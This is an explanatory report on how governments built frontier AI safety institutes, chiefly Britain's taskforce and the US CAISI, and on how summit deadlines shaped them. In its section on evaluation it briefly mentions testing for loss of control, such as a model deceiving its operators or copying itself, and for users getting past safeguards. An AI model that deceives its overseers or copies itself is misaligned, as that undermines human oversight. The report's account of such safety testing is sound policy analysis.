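# How governments organise institutions for frontier AI safety, and how political deadlines shape them

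## What a government AI safety institute is

An AI safety institute is a technical body, inside or backed by a government, that tests the most capable AI systems and advises on their risks. Britain and the United States launched the first two in November 2023, when Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), published a year later, lists seven jurisdictions with an institute or something close to one: Britain, the United States, Japan, the European Union, Singapore, France and Canada.

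The British and American institutes have both changed names. The British one (UK AISI) began as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026.

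Governments announced, staffed or gave a remit to many of these bodies to meet a deadline, such as the opening of a summit or a date set by law. It is hard to establish whether the hurry mattered, and to which parts of an institute, partly because few began without some deadline.

### Frontier AI and evaluation

The institutes deal with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The countries at Bletchley agreed on a longer definition, which covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" and narrower systems that could do harm on a similar scale. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), UK AISI's founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, conceded that the term was contested and promised work on a clearer one. Neither definition has a threshold in computing power or test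 scores, so the frontier moves whenever a developer releases a more capable model, and an institute has to keep rebuilding its tests.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. The British department named four areas for the early evaluations: dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime or chemical weapons; effects on society, such as manipulation and bias; the strength of safeguards; and loss of control, which includes a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself. By May 2024 UK AISI had run tests in three of these areas. Its staff had checked whether models could assist cyber-attacks or supply expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, whether they could act on their own in ways that people might struggle to control, and whether users could get round their safeguards. The list that Araujo and colleagues quote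 does not include effects on society.

There is less agreement about what should follow from a result. Under the department's definition, an evaluation sets no conditions for release, and the institute would neither certify a system as "safe" nor take responsibility for a developer's decision to release it. Araujo and colleagues, by contrast, think evaluations are useful to governments because a result should trigger an action agreed beforehand. The two views are compatible only if a ministry or the developer, rather than the institute, has the power to act and has said in advance what it will do. Car safety works differently, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), because American officials crash the cars, publish the data and then prescribe national standards.

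A test that finds no dangerous ability is also weaker evidence than one that does. If testers get a model to give real help with a weapon, they have shown that it can, but if they fail, the model may lack the ability or they may not have found how to draw it out. The department called this the evaluation-capability gap and made it a research topic for the new institute. Critics at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, add that developers can game some kinds of test, and that examining a model in isolation reveals little about its effects in the sectors where people use it.

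### What governments lacked in early 2023

In early 2023 hardly any government could have run such tests. Safety evaluation had only begun to take off in late 2022, in industry and a few nonprofit groups. Developers of the most advanced systems ran most of the evaluations themselves, without a common standard, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology admitted that governments could not verify the results. Developers also had no clear channel for telling officials what they knew.

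The most obvious gap was in staff. When Ian Hogarth, chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce, the British body that preceded UK AISI, arrived in June 2023, the department had roughly 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher. This was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience and had paused his PhD to join in April. Hogarth reported this in the *Frontier AI Taskforce first progress report* (September 2023) and gave the same count in the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), by which time the institute had more than 30 technical researchers.

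The UK government's 2023 report also quotes Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who said in May of that year that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". Schmidt was giving an opinion, and Hogarth was recruiting and had some reason to make the starting point look bleak. The headcount is harder to dispute, though it covers only one department and excludes the intelligence agencies.

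The department argued that a public body would have two advantages over private testers: it would be independent of commercial pressure, and only a state could apply the very sensitive knowledge needed for evaluations that touch on national security.

### The first wave

Araujo, Fort and Guest, writing for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called the British, American and Japanese institutes the "first wave". They found that all three were technical government institutions with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, rather than AI policy in general, and that none had regulatory powers.

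Araujo and colleagues see advantages in all three. Being part of government probably helped the institutes negotiate access to models, since a company that refused might later be forced to provide it. The technical focus attracted well-known researchers, including Paul Christiano in the United States and Geoffrey Irving in Britain. The narrow mandate kept the institutes small and quick, and because they had no regulatory power, they avoided the procedures and political fights that come with regulating a large industry.

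These explanations are plausible, but three institutes are a weak basis for a model. All were less than a year old at the time and influenced by the same British process, and they differed widely in their work. Only the British institute had published substantial work on evaluations. The American one had detailed plans and around a dozen staff, while the Japanese one had said it would do no research and development and planned to use other institutes' tests.

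The absence of regulatory power has lasted best of the three traits. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page still describes voluntary agreements with developers and voluntary standards. The framework the White House settled in August 2026 for testing models' hacking abilities was also voluntary, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

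The study sorts the institutes' work into three functions, with evaluations running through each:

- **Research** covers new tests and the science behind them. UK AISI released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and has explored safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting.
- **Standards** turn findings into guidance for others. US AISI drafted guidelines on managing the misuse of powerful models, and the Japanese institute mapped its country's business guidelines onto NIST's risk framework.
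- **Cooperation** links governments, companies and scientists. Ten countries and the EU agreed at Seoul in May 2024 to form an international network of institutes.

Institutes did not have to fit this scheme exactly. The British founding paper lists the institute's three functions as evaluations, research and information exchange, and Britain left standard-setting to a separate hub under the Alan Turing Institute.

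Some critics think the model is too narrow because it leaves bias and fairness to others, while some, especially in the United States, think that any emphasis on safety holds back innovation. Others say that institutes duplicate the work of existing standards organisations and, by running the same general tests, each other's work. The most serious worry is capture, meaning that an institute comes to serve the companies it examines. Araujo and colleagues answer that leaving enforcement to other agencies makes it less risky for an institute to cooperate with industry. But an institute that cannot demand access to a model has to stay on good terms with the company that owns it, so its lack of power also makes capture more likely. Araujo and colleagues also acknowledge that a single agency with both expertise and enforcement power might write technically sounder rules.

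### Neighbouring bodies

A regulator can order a company to do something. The EU AI Office is an example, but it also has a safety unit and represents the EU among the institutes.

A standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) produces common rules through a process open to many parties and therefore often slow. Institutes can contribute tests and evidence to that process. The distinction between an institute and a standards body is less clear in the United States, where CAISI sits inside a standards agency and works with its staff.

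An advisory council gives opinions but does not run a laboratory. President Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from one such council, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to ABC News.

Private evaluators such as METR, an American nonprofit, may run much the same tests as an institute, but they lack public authority and access to state secrets. Companies and institutes also build tests together. In October 2026, the firm Scale AI, through a partnership with CAISSI, published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the chemistry risks of models (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

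### The parts of an institute

It helps to take an institute apart, because a deadline can squeeze one part of it and leave the next alone.

An institute's mandate is what the government tells it to do and which risks it must address. CAISSI's mandate covers cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but it also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, which the first-wave description does not suggest. The host body is the ministry or agency that houses the institute. UK AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the Prime Minister broke up that department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The wording of the AI Security Institute's stated mission did not change.

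A government can fund an institute long before it finds specialists to staff it. Britain's AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and in November 2026 it had only an acting director.

Access means being able to use a model, ideally before its release and in enough depth to test it properly. The institutes get this access through agreements, such as the CAISI deals that Digital Watch describes in *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*.

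An institute's accountability depends on whom it answers to and who can check its work. A minister told the UK Parliament that the Taskforce's civil servants were accountable, through a senior official, to the department's permanent secretary, its top civil servant. CAISSI's reporting line is less clear. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Associated Press also reported that CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, although NIST still lists recent material on at least one Chinese model.

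### Four kinds of deadline

Governments want to have something to announce by the date of a summit. Missing that deadline is embarrassing but breaks no law. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the British institute on 26 October 2023, six days before the Bletchley summit. On the summit's second day, the technology secretary, Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told a House of Lords committee that the government would publish the institute's functions and scope that same day. Hosts usually give plenty of notice. For example, the Swiss president confirmed Geneva as the next venue about sixteen months ahead, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

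A legal deadline comes from a statute or an executive order, and a body that misses it has failed to carry out a binding instruction. The EU's AI Act, for instance, phases in developers' duties over three years, and officials need the supporting standards ready before companies have to comply.

Electoral and budget dates seldom require an institute to deliver anything, but they are when ministers can rename it, move it or stop funding it. The British institute's founding paper promised funding for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money.

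Governments set all of an institute's deadlines except companies' release dates. A developer that offers a model for pre-deployment testing in effect decides how many days the testers get. If a firm has no agreement with an institute, testing may start only after release. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment afterwards.

### The summits

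The dates of the first three meetings below come from Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*. The dates for Delhi and Geneva, and the official themes, come from the Press Information Bureau's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) and *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office.

| Date | Place | Host | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | Safety risks of frontier AI |
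| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul | South Korea | Safe, innovative and inclusive AI |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | France | Action and innovation |
| 16–20 February 2026 | New Delhi | India | "Welfare for All, Happiness of All" |
| 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Geneva | Switzerland | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" |

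## How a fixed date can shape a new public body

A summit date can influence what kind of body a government creates, because a minister can set up a unit inside a department in days, while an agency with its own powers usually needs a law and may take years. Political scientists have studied the timing of decisions and the design of agencies for decades, mostly in fields unrelated to AI.

### Policy windows

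The best-known theory of timing comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on health and transport policy in Washington for his book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon described three largely independent streams: problems that officials believe need action, proposals that specialists often work on for years before anyone in power takes an interest, and politics, meaning elections, changes of personnel and the public mood. A policy window is a short period when the three come together and someone with a proposal ready can attach it to a current problem. Some windows open without warning, such as after a disaster, while others open on schedule, as when a budget falls due or a law needs renewal.

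A summit is a policy window with a date set in advance. The host knows the date months ahead and has to build the agenda from whatever is ready by then, which favours proposals that already exist. If Kingdon is right, governments facing a deadline mostly choose among old ideas and produce few new ones. But his theory explains how a subject gets onto the agenda better than it explains the form of the resulting body. It is also hard to refute, because one can nearly always identify a window in hindsight.

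### Agencies as bargains

The American political scientist Terry Moe wrote in a 1989 essay that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective" (quoted in the student notes in Wikisum's *Moe*). Moe argued that a coalition in power expects to lose power one day, so it protects its agency from future opponents with detailed statutes, fixed terms for the people in charge and independence from the executive, even where these make the agency clumsy. Opponents whose votes the coalition needs will press for features that keep the agency weak. The final design reflects what both sides could accept.

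That kind of bargaining happens in a legislature and takes time. A leader in a hurry can avoid much of it by acting alone, as American presidents often have. Howell and Lewis (2002), in *Agencies by Presidential Design*, counted 425 federal agencies founded between 1946 and 1995. Congress created 180 of them by law, and presidents and their appointees created the other 245 through executive orders, departmental orders and reorganisation plans. None of the agencies founded by executive or departmental order had a head with a fixed term, compared with 31 per cent of those founded by law.

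In one of Howell and Lewis's examples, civil rights leaders planned a march on Washington for 1 July 1941 to protest against discrimination in the defence industries. On 25 June President Roosevelt signed an order creating the Fair Employment Practices Commission, and the organisers called off the march. The commission could investigate complaints but had no power to prosecute, and Howell and Lewis conclude that the order mattered largely as a symbol. A bill to strengthen the commission died in committee the next year. Congress could not pass any civil rights measure at the time, so the realistic alternative to a weak commission was to have none. The next four presidents each built on what Roosevelt had started.

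The Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers abroad, had a similar start and did better. President Kennedy created it by executive order after Republicans had dismissed the idea. By the time Congress considered a law to make it permanent, the Peace Corps had 362 staff in Washington and 600 volunteers in eight countries. Closing it would have meant a fight with its supporters.

### Which agencies last

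How much a hurried legal form harms an agency later depends on how long such agencies survive. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) covers 426 American agencies founded between 1946 and 1997 and listed in the government's official manual. By the end of that period, 251 of them were gone. That is 59 per cent, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* correctly reports, although Lewis's paper gives 62.

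Lewis used a Cox proportional hazards model to estimate what affected an agency's risk of ending at a given age, provided it had lasted until then. An agency created by statute had roughly half the risk of one created by executive action (coefficient −0.73, hazard ratio about 0.48). The risk was about 67 per cent higher under a president from a different party than the founding president. It was highest when one party had created the agency while controlling both Congress and the White House, and the other party then took both.

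In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) estimated survival times for nearly the same agencies. Agencies founded by law were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to last fifteen years than those founded by executive action, and 20 to 30 points more likely to last fifty.

A statute probably explains only part of the gap. Congress tends to legislate for agencies that already have supporters, and those supporters defend the agency later. Lewis controlled for an agency's function and for the politics at its founding, but had no direct measure of support among the groups it served.

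The numbers are also hard to apply to AI safety institutes. Lewis left out research institutions, which an institute partly is, and did not count an agency as ended if it had only changed its name or moved whole to another department. An institute could therefore lose half its original purpose and still count as a survivor. An institute's age is also a poor guide to its chance of survival. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argue that politicians end agencies only after learning about them, so the risk does not simply fall as an agency gets older. An institute that has lasted three years may not yet have faced its riskiest period.

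In Britain a statute offers less protection, because a government with a majority can usually change the law. James, Petrovsky and colleagues followed British executive agencies, which carry out work for a department at some distance from ministers, between 1989 and 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially ones with a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than the others. Good technical work may therefore do little to protect an institute, and a launch at a summit brings the kind of attention that seems to raise the risk of closure.

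### Bargaining against the clock

Governments also bargain with companies and with each other before a summit. In experiments, people who bargain tend to settle at the last moment, which economists call the deadline effect. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) also cites a sample of civil court cases in which 70 per cent settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13 per cent on the day itself.

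Their own experiment tested who gains from a deadline. Pairs of players divided 25 tokens worth five cents each. The proposer made an offer, and if the responder rejected it, the proposer could make a higher one or walk away and leave both with nothing. Suppose both players care only about money. With no time limit, the responder should reject every offer until the proposer keeps only one token, which the proposer would still prefer to nothing. With a time limit, the proposer should wait until the last second and offer one token, because the responder can no longer get more by refusing.

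In the laboratory, a deadline moved two or three tokens from one side to the other, compared with the 23 that theory predicts. Responders accepted 13.3 tokens on average without a deadline, 11.5 with a three-minute deadline and 10.5 with a one-minute deadline. When the proposer could turn to a second responder, the average fell from 10.6 tokens without a deadline to 8.5 with a deadline.

In the experiment, the side that could make the last offer had the advantage. Before a summit, that side may well be a company, which can offer a vague promise late and leave the host to accept it or announce nothing. But a host can also keep a company off the stage, and the two will deal with each other for years afterwards, unlike the experiment's participants, who were strangers playing for small sums. The experiment makes it plausible that a deadline weakens the party with more to lose from an empty announcement,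 but it doesn't show which party that was at a given summit.

### The Vaccine Taskforce

In 2023, British ministers said they had based their AI taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, a recent example of how to build something quickly. The government set it up in April 2020 to secure Covid-19 vaccines. Kate Bingham, a life sciences venture capitalist, chaired it from May. She took the post for a limited term without an open competition and reported directly to the Prime Minister. The team combined civil servants with people from industry.

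A panel of ministers took the vaccine investment decisions together, and the government accepted that it would lose some of the money. Normal spending rules would have required several departments to approve each purchase in turn, based on a value-for-money case that nobody could make for an untested vaccine. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, reported in December 2020 that the government had signed contracts for up to 267 million doses of five vaccines, at an expected cost of £2.9 billion. On 8 December a hospital in Coventry gave the first dose of an approved Covid-19 vaccine outside a trial. In 2022 the office found that the vaccination programme had met demanding targets, although uptake remained lower among some ethnic groups.

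Parts of this also apply to AI testing. The expertise was outside government, companies held the product, and an ordinary recruitment round would have taken too long. A chair with direct access to the Prime Minister could get decisions that a mid-ranking official could not.

The differences are larger, though. A vaccine is a defined product, clinical trials show whether it works, and an independent regulator decides whether people may have it. AI testing has no equivalent of the final trial, and the models keep changing. The Vaccine Taskforce was also a customer with billions to spend, which gave companies a reason to cooperate that a testing body cannot offer. It could hand over its work once the country had its doses. An AI institute's work has no natural end, so it needs staff, money and a legal position that will last.

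Copying a success without looking at the failures is also risky. NHS Test and Trace, England's contact-tracing service, also began with an outside chair and emergency money, in May 2020. In March 2021 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found no clear evidence of its overall effectiveness, despite a budget of £37 billion over two years. Neither programme worked towards a fixed date such as a summit, so they are better evidence about emergency government than about deadlines.

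### Promises with a date

Summits mostly produce promises, and researchers have tried to measure whether governments keep them. The economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels scored the economic promises that G7 leaders made between 1975 and 1989, and found an average score of about 0.3, where 1 meant full compliance. Later work, much of it from a group at the University of Toronto, has also examined whether governments are more likely to keep promises that come with a timetable.

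Such a comparison cannot easily separate the effect of a date from governments' choice of which promises get one. Governments have good reason to set dates for promises they already intend to keep, so dated promises could score higher even if the dates had no effect. Isolating the effect would require similar promises whose timetables differed for reasons unrelated to the governments' intentions, and summits seldom provide these.

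The AI summits are an easier case to follow, because the promise was to publish a document. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, all of them said they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a company's written policy for finding and managing severe risks from its models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main terms. Companies had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, explain what they would do if a model reached one, and promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not reduce the risk.

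Four more companies joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records its last additions on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

Twelve of the twenty had published a framework by mid-March 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Of the other eight, six had published nothing, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The dates below come from that list, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga and colleagues, 2024) and, for the South Korean company NAVER, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

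| Period | New frameworks | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to May 2024 | 3 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Rest of 2024 | 2 | Magic, NAVER |
| January to mid-March 2025 | 7 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia |
| Mid-March to December 2025 | 0 | none |

Three of the twelve companies had frameworks before the deadline was set. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that the Seoul commitments drew on those already adopted by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most of the others published close to the deadline. Meta published in the week before the Paris summit, and xAI released a draft on the opening day. No other companies had followed by December 2025, when the updated version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still listed the same twelve. The companies without a framework included all three Chinese signatories.

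This is fairly good evidence that the date affected when companies published, but weaker evidence that it made them publish at all, since the willing ones might have done so by the summer anyway. The silence after March suggests that a summit deadline loses its effect once the summit is over, and the eight companies that missed this one faced no consequences.

The documents were also incomplete. In a press release on 19 February 2025, the American watchdog group The Midas Project said that most signatories had failed to meet every part of the pledge (*New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). By December, after several companies had revised their texts, METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight, although the pledge had called for both.

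Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. The criteria are much stricter than what the companies had signed up to, and they measure what a document contains rather than what a company does. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the field's youth does not fully explain the low scores. Many of the gaps were in the parts of the frameworks that would commit a company to act. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who could make the final decision.

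Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks in later versions without clearly explaining why. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reported that the largest ones had weakened key commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company can revise its own policy whenever it likes, so these promises are easier to undo than almost any public body.

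### Six predictions

These theories and cases suggest six hypotheses about how deadlines may shape AI safety institutes.

1. Leaders announce an institute before officials have designed it. A remit, budget and legal basis that were ready before the announcement would count against this. So would bodies with no deadline that came about in the same order, since politicians often announce first and work out the details later.
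2. Governments choose legal forms that need no new law. The clearest counterexample would be an institute that a legislature created by statute in time for a summit. In the United States the prediction is a weak test, because more than half of the agencies in Howell and Lewis's count began without legislation anyway.
3. The first staff are borrowed from other departments, universities and companies, or come in through exceptions to the hiring rules. If an institute still relies on such people years later, the likelier cause is a shortage of specialists or low public pay.
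4. Early work favours things a minister can show on the day, such as a signed declaration, a famous recruit or a demonstration. Slower work, such as finding out whether a test predicts real harm, waits. This fails if an institute's output is spread evenly over the year, or if its most substantial results tend to appear far from any summit.
5. The founding documents leave the hardest questions open, including whether the institute can demand access to a model and who must act on a bad result. Documents that settled these points would refute the prediction. If the questions are still open long after the summit, then hurry was probably not the main reason, and governments either disagreed or preferred not to decide.
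6. Later governments can easily rename, redirect or close what an earlier one set up in a hurry. An institute without a statute that kept its mandate through a hostile change of government would count against this, as would bodies founded by law that changed just as much.

The most serious alternative explanation to all six is that the summits were incidental. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and the alarm and excitement that followed gave governments a reason to act even without a summit to prepare for. They might have chosen small, informal units because the technology was new and moving fast.

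If ChatGPT led governments to create AI safety institutes, governments with no summit to attend should have created similar bodies at about the same time, and the launches should be scattered across 2023 and 2024. If the summits mattered, launches should cluster in the days before them, and institutes that faced a deadline should differ in form from those that did not. Both explanations could be partly true if ChatGPT gave governments a reason to act and the summits determined when they acted. In that case, the summit date may explain much about an institute's launch and early output but very little about why it exists.

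## How Britain's taskforce became a safety institute during 2023

In March 2023 the British government announced a taskforce to help the country build and use AI. By November its purpose was to test AI models for dangers, and other officials in its department had kept the rest of its work. No minister announced this change. The taskforce's stated purpose shifted from one document to the next, and the order of the shifts is the best evidence of what caused them.

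| Date in 2023 | Occasion | Stated purpose of the body | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Integrated Review Refresh | Advance national capability in foundation models; advise ministers | No safety task |
| 29 March | White paper on regulation | Build capability and help Britain benefit from it | A matter for regulators and a central risk team |
| 24 April | First £100 million | National capability, wide adoption, pilots in public services | A way to win the trust that adoption needs; a field in which to set a global standard |
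| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of three AI companies | Better public services | A second task, with an international purpose |
| 7 June | Announcement of the summit | "Build and adopt" safe AI | Part of the general description |
| 18 June | Appointment of Ian Hogarth | Safety research and national capability | "A key focus" until the summit |
| 7 September | New name | Evaluate risk at the frontier | The main purpose |
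| 19 September | Statement to Parliament | Safety research, national capability, public-sector uses | One of three tasks |
| 26 October | Sunak's speech | Test new types of AI, as a new institute | The whole purpose |
| 2 November | Launch of the institute | Evaluations, safety research, information exchange | The whole purpose |

### A programme for national capability

The UK government first announced the taskforce in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of its foreign and security policy. It cited ChatGPT and Google's Bard as signs of what foundation models could do, and promised a joint taskforce with industry to advance "UK sovereign capability" in them. The phrase could mean anything from a British-owned model to British skill in using foreign ones. One of the taskforce's first jobs would be to present "a clear mission" for advancing AI in Britain. Tech Monitor found it unclear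 what form the taskforce would take or what it would produce, though analysts hoped it would call for a national language model.

Ministers announced the taskforce before anyone had designed it, and months before they announced a summit. A summit deadline therefore cannot be the only reason governments announce institutions before working out the details.

Ministers treated regulation as a separate matter. The UK government's white paper of 29 March, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, in their own sectors. Ministers planned no new regulator and, at first, no new law, although they expected to later require regulators to take account of the principles. They thought it "premature" to regulate foundation models specifically, because new rules might stifle innovation and slow adoption.

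They listed "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" among the improbable but severe dangers that a new central risk team would monitor. They also raised the possibility of making developers report models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. But the taskforce had no part in either plan. Donelan (2023), in *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper*, told Parliament that the taskforce would choose and deliver the right investments in foundation models so that Britain "builds its capability".

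On 24 April, the UK government announced the taskforce's initial funding in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. The taskforce would spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services, which would create opportunities for British firms. The first public-service pilots would start within six months. The taskforce would also help decide how to invest about £900 million more that the Budget had set aside for computing.

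Safety was part of the April plan, mainly because businesses and the public would not adopt systems they did not trust. The government also wanted the taskforce to act as a "global standard bearer for AI safety". Donelan said that the greatest capability Britain could develop was in the safety and reliability of such systems, and that the taskforce would prioritise this. Her remark makes the later change look less abrupt, but the planned spending was still on infrastructure, procurement and pilots, with no mention of a team to test companies' models.

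### Safety moves up the list

On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. Their joint statement, in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), covers risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI* described the statement as the Prime Minister's first public acknowledgement of such a threat. Under the statement, the companies would work with the taskforce to improve public services, and the taskforce would develop approaches to AI safety that could inform other countries.

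TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives Sunak a more active part in the meeting. It says that after a polite discussion of economic opportunities, he surprised his visitors by turning to the risks. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told the magazine that he asked why the three had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He also invited them to the planned summit and got them to promise early access to models.

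The government's announcement of 7 June dates the experts' warning to "last week", after the meeting, which does not fit the magazine's account. The three may already have signed a text that was not yet public, or the magazine's sources may have merged two conversations when recalling them twenty months later. The joint statement, issued on the day of the meeting, confirms that the talks covered existential threats but does not identify who raised them.

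Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, before a meeting with President Biden in Washington. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* promised an autumn summit on the risks of AI, "including frontier systems", but gave no exact date. It still described the taskforce as a body to help "build and adopt the next generation of safe AI".

Eleven days later, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* named safety research "in the run up to" the summit as a key focus for the coming months. This was the first official description to tie the taskforce's priorities to the summit. In the same announcement, the government still promised to build British capability, and Sunak's comment began with economic growth and better public services.

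Hogarth was a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. To deal with conflicts of interest, he agreed to measures that included selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. The chair of a national investment programme would have needed similar rules, but they mattered even more once the taskforce's job was to test products from companies he might have invested in.

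### Preparing for Bletchley

Bletchley Park announced that it would host the summit in November, with about three months left to prepare. The Prime Minister had by then appointed two representatives to negotiate with other countries: Matt Clifford, who had advised on the taskforce since April, and Jonathan Black. On 4 September the government opened formal talks and published five objectives:

- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI;
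- a process for international cooperation;
- safety measures for individual organisations;
- joint research, including evaluations;
- examples of AI used for good.

The taskforce could contribute most directly to the shared understanding of risk and to the research. On 7 September, eight weeks before the summit, it published its first progress report and changed its name from the Foundation Model Taskforce to the Frontier AI Taskforce. "Foundation model" describes how developers train a system and how widely others can adapt it, whereas "frontier AI" emphasises capability. In the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), ministers explained that the new name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating risks to public safety and global security.

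The report opened with a seven-member advisory board. Three members were national security officials: the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser and the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. Two were AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, and one was a senior doctor, Helen Stokes-Lampard. The seventh was Clifford, who became vice-chair to connect the taskforce's work with preparations for the summit. The taskforce had no record of its own, and a board like this gave it some standing with foreign governments and AI companies. No member came from a trade union, a consumer group or a regulator.

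Several of the first partnerships were also tied to the summit date. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) planned to assess risks "just beyond the frontier" before the summit with ARC Evals, the evaluation group later known as METR. In the same period, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, would help it reach other scientists, and David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher, would help scope its research programme. Other partnerships were not tied to that date. The security firm Trail of Bits would study cyber risks, and two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project would help design tests of AI's effects on society.

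The taskforce's new director, Ollie Ilott, came from Sunak's private office and had run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team in the first year of the pandemic. Hogarth praised his "General Groves" energy, a reference to the officer who ran the American atomic bomb project. Ilott knew how to get decisions out of Downing Street, which was probably as useful as technical knowledge with the summit so close.

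On 26 October the government released a paper on the risks of frontier AI for the delegates to discuss. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, the paper drew partly on intelligence assessments. Eight outside experts commented on it, including Bengio and Christiano from the advisory board and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI.

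The UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) was a discussion document, not official policy. It covered harms to society first, then misuse, then loss of control. It acknowledged that some experts thought some of the risks were overstated, and that the AI agents of the day often got stuck in loops or failed at crucial steps. It concluded that more research was needed. On the day the paper appeared, Sunak announced an institute to carry out such research.

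The taskforce contributed a series of demonstrations at the start of the summit. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, explained that the aim was to ground the talks in evidence and to show that a government could build the technical skill to evaluate AI systems. Demonstrations suit an audience of ministers because they can make a risk concrete in minutes. They are less useful for estimating how common or severe a problem would be in ordinary use, which takes longer.

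### What happened to the other tasks

On 19 September, twelve days after the change of name, the government told Parliament that the taskforce still had three jobs: researching safety, strengthening British AI capability and developing uses for frontier models in the public sector. The progress report had described only safety research as its mission. For several weeks, ministers and the taskforce's leadership gave different accounts of its purpose.

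The launch on 2 November settled this by giving the institute the safety research and evaluations and leaving the other two jobs with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology "as policy functions". Civil Service World reported the split the next day in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023). Since the taskforce had always been part of the department, no work had to move to another ministry. But the capability and public-service work lost its outside chair, its name and its place in the Prime Minister's speeches.

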